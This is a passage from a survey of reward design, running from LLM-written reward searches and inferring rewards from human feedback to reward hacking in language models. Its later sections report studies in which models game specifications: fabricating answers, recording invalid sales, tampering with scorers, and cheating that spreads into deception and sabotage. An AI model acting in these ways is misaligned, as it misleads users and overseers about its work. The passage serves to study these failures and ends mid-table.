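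2. It writes 16 reward functions as computer code. Some may not run, but a batch of 16 always contained at least one that did.
3. The system trains a policy on each working reward and scores the policy with a fitness function, a separate measure of success that people have written.
4. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and records how the fitness and each term of that reward changed during training.
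5. The model reads this record and writes 16 modified versions of the winner. It may change a weight, change the shape of a term or add a new one.

A search repeats this for five rounds, training up to 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. The resulting rewards did at least as well as the researchers' own on 24 of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. Without the record of individual terms, scores on one set of nine tasks fell by 28.6% on average, presumably because a single score shows that a reward failed but not which term to change.

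The comparison favours the search because the search picks its rewards using the same fitness function used to judge the results. But it also handicaps the search, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

Many of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, especially on hard tasks, and a few correlated negatively but performed much better than the human rewards. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human reward, the result beat both that reward and a search from scratch, even if the human reward was poor. They suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward, because that takes experience with reinforcement learning. Hungry Thirsty also shows this difficulty, since the variables were given and the mistakes were in the numbers assigned to them. Inexperience explains those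 mistakes less well, because Booth's participants had experience with reinforcement learning.

The method adjusts the terms and weights automatically, but people still have to supply the fitness function. They must know which outcomes matter and how much, and the search can find any loophole in the function they write.

### When the score leaves something out

Ma and colleagues say that some behaviour, such as running with a stable gait, is hard to express as a formula. For a simulated humanoid, they therefore gave the model writing the reward function a person's comments instead of the record of training. When the person commented that the robot moved like a duck, with its torso very low, the model added a reward for height and a penalty for a low torso. The next robot hopped on one foot. The model then added a penalty for unequal use of the legs but dropped the penalty for a low torso,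 which the person had to ask it to restore. Twenty people uninvolved in the work compared videos of the final robot with videos of one trained on the best automatic reward, and a large majority preferred the final robot, though it ran a little slower.

The person in this exchange only had to recognise the duck walk and the hopping as wrong, which is much easier than foreseeing them. But this works only for faults that show in a video.

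*DrEureka* (2024) adapts the method to robots that must work outside the simulator. A policy can often raise its simulated score by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally, so a search guided by that score tends to favour rewards without safety terms. Adding these terms by hand afterwards is risky because too large a term can make the robot excessively cautious, just as a large crash penalty can keep a car parked. *DrEureka* instead puts the request for safe, smooth movement in the task description, though a person still has to think of including it. The language model can then balance that request against the task's other goals while writing the reward.

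Language models also make the same mistakes as people when they write rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write rewards for small grid tasks. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps in any direction added up to about as much as reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Other rewards failed because the model misread the simulator's interface, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

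Wang and colleagues then let the model revise each reward up to three times. After a short training run, it received the results, a list of common mistakes and an automatic diagnosis. A high reward with a low success rate, for instance, triggered a warning about reward hacking. These are the success rates after full training:

| Task | No added reward | One attempt by the model | With revisions | Written by people |
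|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8 × 8 grid) | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Corridor with a hidden key | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Crossing lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The 58% is an average over rewards that mostly either worked or failed outright. On the last two tasks, where the agent could already learn something from the original reward, any help from the model made the results worse.

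The list of mistakes seems to account for much of the benefit. When the model got only the numerical results and a request to improve, performance on the corridor task fell from 87% to 12%. With the list but no diagnosis, it reached 71%, and the remaining gap from 87% was too uncertain to treat as a real difference. In a stricter test, the model received the list and a full description of the interface before its first attempt. Revising then brought no statistically clear gain for any of three language models on either task tested. The warning about reward hacking could even reduce performance. In a small rerun with three training runs per version, performance on the corridor task rose from 71% to 100% without the warning, probably because it had led the model to rewrite rewards that were working.

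### Six methods and 30 design choices

Researchers have since proposed many variations on this loop. Some keep several good rewards instead of one, some screen rewards before training, and some replace the fitness function with a vision-language model that visually evaluates the robot's behaviour. Papers tend to test their variations with different simulators and language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, puts 14 of these methods into one framework called BIRD, so that they differ only in design.

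The researchers compared six of the methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four. REvolve, which maintains several separate groups of rewards, did best on three of the four sets of tasks. The other methods' results were hard to tell apart.

They also took 30 individual design choices, some from published methods and some their own, and switched each one on in up to three methods across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

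- using the version of the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring rewards by whether the policy succeeds at the task
- letting the model see the last four exchanges of the search

Most of the rest had small or uncertain effects, though their inventors had good reason to expect many of them to work. The researchers combined a few simple choices into two methods that ranked first and second overall. Booth similarly found that human designers' intuitions about rewards carried over poorly from one setting to another.

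The searches worked without bringing the rewards closer to those that experts had written for these environments. Over five rounds, the distance between them, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, stayed about the same or grew slightly for most methods. Closeness didn't predict success either, with a correlation of −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another. Different formulas can evidently train equally good policies, at least as the benchmark measures them, so a designer can't confirm that a generated reward is good by checking that it looks like an expert's.

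### What two people saw in the videos

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained robots without knowing which method had produced each clip. They used two five-point scales, one for whether the robot had completed the task and one for whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

On two tasks, a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl. Of the 67 policies in the clips, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with the environment. The robots flailed their limbs, and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check whether the learning algorithm caused this, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the nine, so the problem is the reward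 itself.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate reward in the environment, which is based on human preferences. That score was grounds for rejecting the policy, but a search guided by the reference reward would not use it.

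These results can't establish how common such behaviour is. There were only two raters, and both helped write the paper and knew the study's purpose. The researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores, so the sample doesn't represent trained policies in general. Even if the nine walking and crawling clips were independent, judging all nine unnatural would be compatible with a true rate of natural behaviour as high as 28%. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (rank correlation 0.54, 17 clips) than about completion (0.83, 24 clips), though they agreed almost completely about the humanoids.

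But some of the findings depend little or not at all on the raters. A simulator measured the force on the arm, and one case is enough to show that a high score doesn't rule out injury. The robot that hops backwards also shows that the walking reward has a loophole, whatever anyone thinks of its style. The study doesn't show that language models write worse rewards than people do, because people wrote the reference rewards that allowed this behaviour.

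The clips also show a limit on replacing human observers with a vision-language model. Human ratings of completion followed the benchmark score closely on simple tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but much less on tasks of physical care (0.36), where the camera often could not show whether the tool was touching the patient. For poor policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as people's were, but for the best policies they were about twice as far off. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving such a model measurements that a video doesn't show, such as speed. For the scratching robot, that would mean adding contact force, which someone would first have to know is important.

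## Inferring the intended reward from people

Automatic searches for rewards still depend on a measure of success that somebody has written. Other methods infer which rewards people might plausibly want from evidence such as a draft reward function, a choice between two video clips or a correction to a robot's path.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so she rewards the robot for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

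The method assumes only that Alice's reward works well in the environments she had in mind. Let the reward for a run be a weighted sum $w\cdot\phi$, where φ counts things such as steps and grass cells. If $w$ holds the weights Alice really wants, the probability that she writes the proxy weights $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ holds the average counts for a robot that follows the proxy in the training environment, and β is higher for a more reliable designer. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy she might have written. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over true rewards:

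$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Suppose each step earns a reward of −1, and the robot can cross a lawn in four steps, two of them on grass, or go round it in six. Alice can include a grass penalty, which makes the robot go round, or leave it out, which makes the robot cross. If she minds grass, and each grass cell is worth an extra −2 to her, going round is worth −6 and crossing −8. With β = 1, she then includes the penalty with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8})$, or 0.88. If she doesn't mind grass, crossing is worth −4 and the probability is 0.12. Alice did include the penalty, so if the two cases were equally likely beforehand, there is now an 88% chance that she minds grass.

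Neither route touches lava, so these figures are the same whether she would hate lava, like it or not care. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about lava. On a new map, the robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them through lava, or in eight steps around it. In this example, three values for lava are equally likely.

| Value of a lava cell | Return, through the lava | Return, around it |
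|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +20 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

A robot that maximised the average return would still drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which requires a reference point for measuring returns. If the robot measured returns relative to the route through the lava, that route would score 0 in each row and the detour 16, −4 and −24, so the lava route would have the better worst case. The method worked best in their tests when the robot measured returns relative to typical behaviour in the training environment, which contains no lava.

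They tried the method on simulated maps with 5% lava. In one version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell and had no lava detector. It still mostly avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly, but did worse when the reward used a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

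Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a drawback of this caution, which is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also works only if the robot's features can express the true reward. Its basic assumption often fails, as it did for about half of the experts in the study by Booth and colleagues. In CoastRunners, the lagoon was part of the training environment, so the method would treat circling in it as evidence of what the designers wanted.

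### One environment at a time

Designers who tune a single reward for several environments often fix the behaviour in one and break it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let people write a separate reward $\tilde w_i$ for each environment $M_i$ and combine them as independent pieces of evidence:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1,\dots,\tilde w_N) \propto P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

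Two studies compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing one reward for all of them. In the first, 30 online workers used sliders to set weights for five grid maps. In the second, 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that moved near a person and a vase. Each participant tried both approaches. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and in new environments the gap between the true reward earned and the best possible was 69.8% smaller.

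On a wider range of grid maps, the savings fell to 25.7% of the time and 43.6% of the loss. Separate rewards helped most when each map had three or four of the five terrains. Maps with all five were each about as hard as the whole problem, while both approaches were easy when maps had only two. Ratner and colleagues also chose the features and showed participants the path the robot should take, so participants only had to turn a known behaviour into numbers. A designer wouldn't have that help.

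Somebody also has to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let a program propose them. It keeps a distribution over rewards and looks for the environment $M$ in which a new reward from the designer would reduce the uncertainty most:

$$\text{value of } M = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{the designer's reward for } M)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is. An environment has zero value if all plausible rewards lead to the same behaviour in it, because the designer's answer would not rule out any of those rewards.

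In their test, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the proposed environments led to better rewards than random environments or the most crowded ones. A designer looking for hard cases would probably have skipped one of the proposals, a nearly empty road with two other cars, but the current reward caused a crash there.

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their university to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward, so He and Dragan counted faults such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road. The proposed environments again led to the fewest faults, though the comparison rests on only 36 reward designs. In some of the environments where the experts rated the car's behaviour worst, the car committed none of the listed faults, for example when it narrowly missed another car. The program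 can propose only environments that its simulator can produce, so a simulator without stop signs, like the one in which Sisask and colleagues trained their cars, could never reveal that the reward has no term for them.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train agents with no written reward. Three processes run side by side:

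- The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a neural network predicts.
- A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls them equal or skips the pair.
- Training adjusts the network so that its predicted rewards explain the choices so far.

The link between rewards and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If $\hat r(A)$ is the total predicted reward over clip $A$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

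$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

The person should choose A 73% of the time if its total is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random. Developers of language models now train graders on comparisons in much the same way.

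With 700 human comparisons, agents did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained with human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car.

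The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was much less elegant.

The comparisons have to continue while the agent learns. In one test, a program that knew the true reward replaced the human judges and compared only clips from the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably contained nothing like these rallies, so the program had never ranked them below better play.

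### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward from nothing discards whatever the designer already got right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and learns only a correction, $g$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

People compare runs of the policy trained on the current reward with runs of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. If the written reward already ranks a pair of runs as people do, the method keeps the correction $g$ close to zero. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better run's, because most loopholes come from rewarding something too highly. In the highway example, a person would prefer a run in which the car merges, so the correction would reduce the reward for waiting on the on-ramp.

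On the traffic, epidemic and glucose tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues also used, this approach matched or beat learning from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons. But a program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random error, so the tests did not include judges who misunderstood the task.

### Different rewards behind the same choices

Even unlimited feedback may not determine which reward people have in mind. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the reward. For example, comparisons of whole runs from one starting state can't reveal whether the reward includes potential-based shaping, though this ambiguity is harmless if the designer only wants the best policy.

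Perfectly consistent judges can reveal less about how much they value each outcome than judges who make mistakes. Suppose someone always ranks outcome A above B and B above C. If A is worth 2 and C is worth 0, B might be worth 0.8 or 1.2. The ranking is the same either way, but an even chance of A or C is worth 1 on average, which is better than B if B is worth 0.8 and worse if B is worth 1.2. If the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose B over C 69% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second, so enough repeated choices would distinguish the two values. This works only if people make mistakes exactly as the formula assumes.

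Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, and the ambiguity matters more when a designer uses that reward in another environment. Suppose an action leads to a dry floor or a puddle with equal probability, and the true reward is 0 either way. A learned reward of +100 for the dry floor and −100 for the puddle has the same average, so it fits every demonstration equally well. In a building where the action leads to the dry floor 90% of the time, the learned reward gives the action an expected reward of 80 instead of 0.

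Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards may depend on the next state, a reward that fits the demonstrations can assign any value to actions whose outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons of short clips determine more about the reward, at least under the Bradley–Terry formula, but they do not determine the reward for steps that could not happen in the original environment, such as stepping onto lava. Inverse reward design can't remove the ambiguity either, but it makes the robot cautious where the ambiguity matters.

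### Rewards that fail to train a second agent

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the agent that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test by freezing the learned reward, training a new agent on it from scratch and measuring that agent's true reward. The comparisons used to learn the reward came from a program with access to the true reward.

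On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues gave the original agent between 1 million and 8 million steps of practice in total, without changing the number of comparisons. More practice improved the original agent but made the new agents worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running. They suspect that the reward network therefore learned little about how to get from poor running to good running. Beginners need the reward to guide them through that improvement, while skilled agents do not.

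The researchers saw another cause more directly in a small world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the network had little data about the outer room and sometimes predicted high rewards there by mistake. New agents trained on a single network's predictions performed erratically, and many earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, which partly cancels such errors, every new agent did at least as well as the original. More practice did not clearly worsen the problem in these small worlds, so the HalfCheetah result may not be general.

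A designer who needs only one policy for one environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward. The failure matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or interpret it as a description of what people want.

### What the judges can see

In one of OpenAI's experiments with comparisons, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its attempts on a screen from a single camera angle. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, blocking the camera's view, which looked like a grasp on the screen although the hand held nothing. The learned reward may have predicted the judges' approval quite accurately, but that approval was based only on the camera image. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

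The judges couldn't tell how far away the hand was, and more comparisons from the same angle would have reinforced their mistake. Someone had to notice the problem before it could be fixed. As Dharna and colleagues observe, putting a person in the loop is a natural response to agents that exploit a score, but the agents can then exploit the person's perception.

Judges can also reward impossible behaviour when an agent trains inside a learned model of the world. If the model wrongly lets the agent pass through a wall, people may prefer the clip in which it does so because the agent reaches the goal sooner. *RENEW* (2026) proposes asking people which clip is physically plausible and using their answers to correct the model instead of the reward. This suits errors that everyone can recognise, such as passing through walls, but would help less with physics that the judges don't know.

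### What the judges believe

Most methods of this kind assume that people know how the environment works. Suppose someone wrongly thinks the ground is icy and takes ten extra steps to avoid a tile beside a hole. If the reward is −1 for each step and −100 for falling, and she expects to slip one time in three, the detour is sensible. A method that assumes she knows the ground is firm can explain the detour only by inferring a penalty of at least 10 for stepping on the tile. An agent trained on that inferred reward will make detours on safe ground too.

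Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether feedback depends on such beliefs. In a randomised trial, 211 people helped plan routes for an elf to reach a cookie across grids with holes. The maps showed either grass or ice. Everyone had the same goal, but half read that the ground was stable and the cliff edges safe, while the rest read that it was slippery and the edges dangerous.

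Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge. Then they gave feedback in three ways: they chose between two routes, dragged points on a planned route to correct it, and placed obstacles to stop Elfie and make her replan. They never saw her walk, so they could not revise their beliefs by watching her. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

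| Scenery | Shift in feedback through the rated danger | Remaining shift |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.33 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The shifts add up to about one standard deviation in each setting. This total is more certain than the individual shifts, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the danger ratings. Some of the remaining shift may come from people doing what they thought the instructions hinted at. The researchers detected no difference in the effect between the three kinds of feedback, so a designer can't expect to avoid it by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

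The instructions were blunt, the world was simple and nearly all the participants came from one university, so real misunderstandings may have smaller or less regular effects. The trial also collected feedback without training an agent on it. Still, a method that ignores people's beliefs seems unlikely to recover the right reward when their answers change this much while the goal stays the same.

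People's preferences can also depend on what they believe about the agent. Someone might want a robot to take a narrow path beside a cliff only if they think it is sure-footed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reports a study in which people's preferences changed with how capable they thought the agent was.

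A method can try to estimate people's beliefs along with their reward, but then each detour has two possible explanations, and feedback alone often can't show which is correct. Letting people watch the agent might correct their beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may stop the agent before it steps on the tile they are wrong about.

### Who still needs to know the domain

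OpenAI introduced learning from comparisons as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions, and it removed that need for backflips. People who would struggle to balance the terms of a formula can say which of two jumps looks better without any experience in reinforcement learning.

Methods that infer the reward from people still depend on someone's knowledge of the task. In a task with a four-legged robot, human feedback clearly beat simulated feedback, apparently because the researchers had told the judges to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. That instruction served the same purpose as a term in a reward function, and giving it required knowing that standing upright was useful. In the other methods, domain knowledge enters through the features, the training environments, the camera angle and the judges' beliefs about how the world works. A mistake in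 any of these can be harder to find than a bad weight in a reward function, because there is no line in a formula for a colleague to question. Asking judges what they expect to happen before asking what they prefer, as the Elfie trial did, is one easy precaution.

Comparisons that need expert judgement can also take longer. The contractors in the 2017 experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison, so thousands of comparisons took only a few hours. If a specialist has to study each pair for five minutes, 5,500 comparisons take about 458 hours. Repairing a written reward should need far fewer comparisons, but somebody first has to write a reward that is mostly right.

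## Tests and graders as rewards for language models

A language model can learn tone or helpfulness from people's comparisons, but programming tasks are easier to score because a computer can run the program and check the result. Developers now train language models on large collections of such tasks, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They rely heavily on this method to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering.

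The model is the policy. A run starts with a task in words, and each action adds some text or, if the model has tools, a command. The reward usually comes at the end, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The model typically makes several attempts at each task, and training makes whatever it did in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score comes from one of three sources:

- software tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs
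- an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a stored one
- a grader model, which is another language model that scores the work, often against written criteria

These rewards follow the textbook advice to reward what the designer wants achieved and leave the method open. They are still proxies, because each measures only part of the outcome.

### What the scores miss

Suppose the task is to write a program that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. The developer tests the program on 1996, 2000, 2023 and 2024.

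| Program | Reward | Correct for the years 1801 to 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 1 | 400 of 400 |
| Every fourth year is a leap year | 1 | 397 of 400 |
| "Yes" for 1996, 2000 and 2024, "no" for everything else | 1 | 306 of 400 |

The last program contains no rule, but training reinforces all three equally. If the developer adds ten hidden years drawn at random from this range, the memorised list passes only about 7% of the time, while the every-fourth-year program still passes 93% of the time. A test on 1900 would always catch that program, but only someone who knows the rule about centuries would think to add it.

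A wrong test does more damage than a missing one. A developer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year might add a test that expects "yes" for 1900. The correct program then earns 0 and the faulty one earns 1, so training discourages the right answer.

An answer checker grades only the final answer, so it can reward a bad method. Someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 correctly gets 1/4, but cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. Varied questions eventually expose most bad methods, but this happens slowly when answers are easy to guess. On yes-or-no questions, for example, guessing earns a reward of 0.5 on average.

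Grader models can score essays and other work that has no single right answer, but they have biases. Suppose a grader rates quality out of ten and also adds 0.1 for every 100 words. Padding an answer with 1,000 words then raises its score as much as improving its quality from 7 to 8, and is much easier.

### How a shortcut spreads

A shortcut that is rare at first can take over if it earns more than honest work. Say 2% of attempts use a shortcut that always passes, and the rest are honest and pass with probability $p$. In an idealised form of training, each round multiplies the probability of an approach by $e$ to the power of its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If $s_k$ is the shortcut's share after $k$ rounds, then

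$$\frac{s_{k+1}}{1-s_{k+1}} = e^{\,1-p}\,\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}$$

When honest attempts pass 5% of the time, the shortcut makes up most attempts after five rounds. When they pass 95% of the time, this takes 78 rounds, and when they always pass, it never happens. Real training also raises the honest pass rate $p$, so the model may learn to do the task before most of its attempts use the shortcut. This agrees with the earlier finding that the better of two problem-solvers stayed honest while the weaker one went back to cheating.

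### Two evaluations from May 2026

Developers rarely publish what happens during training, so outside researchers mostly test finished models. They tell the model how its work will be scored but give it no reward, and they look for behavior that training may have produced.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its users and developers don't want. In a data-entry setting, one task file is empty, and the model has information that the checker tests only the answer's format. The model games the specification if it invents an answer without mentioning that the file is empty. In a sales setting, the model can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. A customer-service model has to give every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers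 measure how much more often it leaves out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. Two programming settings include a deliberately incorrect test, so a program can pass every test only by getting that case wrong.

All the frontier models the researchers tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Whether all of this is misbehaviour is debatable, since a model told to pass the tests has in one sense followed instructions by passing them. The researchers concede that some tasks may be ambiguous, but reply that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the specification, which suggests that the intended behaviour was clear enough.

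*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether models take shortcuts when honest work would succeed. Working on an isolated computer, thirteen models attempted four kinds of task: building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up code and reconstructing missing records. The system logged every command, and fixed rules then flagged runs in which the model used answers left among the files, tampered with the scoring or fabricated an intermediate result. A separate program checked whether the final output was correct, so a run could be both correct and flagged.

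Each task also had a hard version, with more data, decoys and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Runs that succeeded without using a shortcut took a median of 12 commands on the standard version and 23 on the hard one.

| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
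| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, though the increases for models with rates near zero were too small to be individually significant. Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Exploits became much more common in chains of five steps, where the fifth step is the first whose result the model cannot check on its own.

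The low rates are less certain than they look. Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 runs they had not flagged and found no missed exploits, but the miss rate could still be almost 6%, which is higher than the standard rates of eight of the 13 models. The breakdown by task is also odd. The confidence intervals imply about 280 scored attempts per model, or roughly 70 for each kind of task, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%, yet the rates listed for DeepSeek-V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

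### Does more reinforcement learning make it worse?

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models with publicly available weights before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. All four gamed the specification more often afterward, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a model that had already been trained on the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Averaged over the models, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others. The larger increase in coding is what one would expect if the models learned the habit from coding problems, which made up much of their training.

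However, part of the increase reflects greater ability. Some earlier models made so little progress on the data-entry task that they never had a chance to game it.

Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows a much larger difference, 0.6% for V3 against 13.9% for R1-Zero. The two models share an architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Thaman calls the comparison observational because everything after the initial training differs, not just the amount of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to produce a high rate, since the two Claude 4.5 models in the study were also trained with it and had no flagged runs on standard tasks.

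Reward hacking can be hard to produce even on purpose. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, but its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to learn the exploits through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. Models from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily in separate experiments that trained on examples.

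Letting a trained model reason for longer affected gaming less than training did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six models, and all of them gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also had at least one setting where the rate fell at high effort. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

### Instructions and locked files

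A developer can tell the model what to do when a task is impossible. In the data-entry setting, an instruction to skip any task it couldn't solve brought the gaming rate below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar instruction helped less in the programming settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried forbidding the specific exploit in each setting, which nearly eliminated invalid sales but again had only a modest effect on programming. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody can list every exploit in advance.

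Thaman changed the environment instead, restricting the files the model could see, protecting the scoring code, varying the intermediate outputs and checking each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 13 models' standard rates average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably covers a different mix of runs. Protecting the scoring code was the most effective single measure, cutting exploits by 41.5%. Thaman regards the original set-up as common practice in public benchmarks, so many developers could still take these precautions. But they block shortcuts people have already seen, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler ones.

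### What faulty graders teach beyond the task

A model rewarded for cheating on coding tasks may also learn to misbehave in other settings. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), using coding environments in which the model could run tools. According to Thaman's summary, a model that learned to exploit its rewards there also showed harmful behaviour elsewhere in some evaluations, including deception and acts resembling sabotage. Certain countermeasures reduced the effect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which cheating learned in training developed into more serious misconduct.

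Training might also teach a model to aim for whatever its grader rewards. When the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves just like one that aims for what users want, so ordinary test scores would not reveal the difference.

If habits learned from faulty graders generally carry over to other tasks, a loophole does more harm than spoiling one task. In the leap-year example, the developer would get a useless program and a model slightly more inclined to look for what the tests check.

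### The figures from December 2026

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports some of the scores below and explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

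| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
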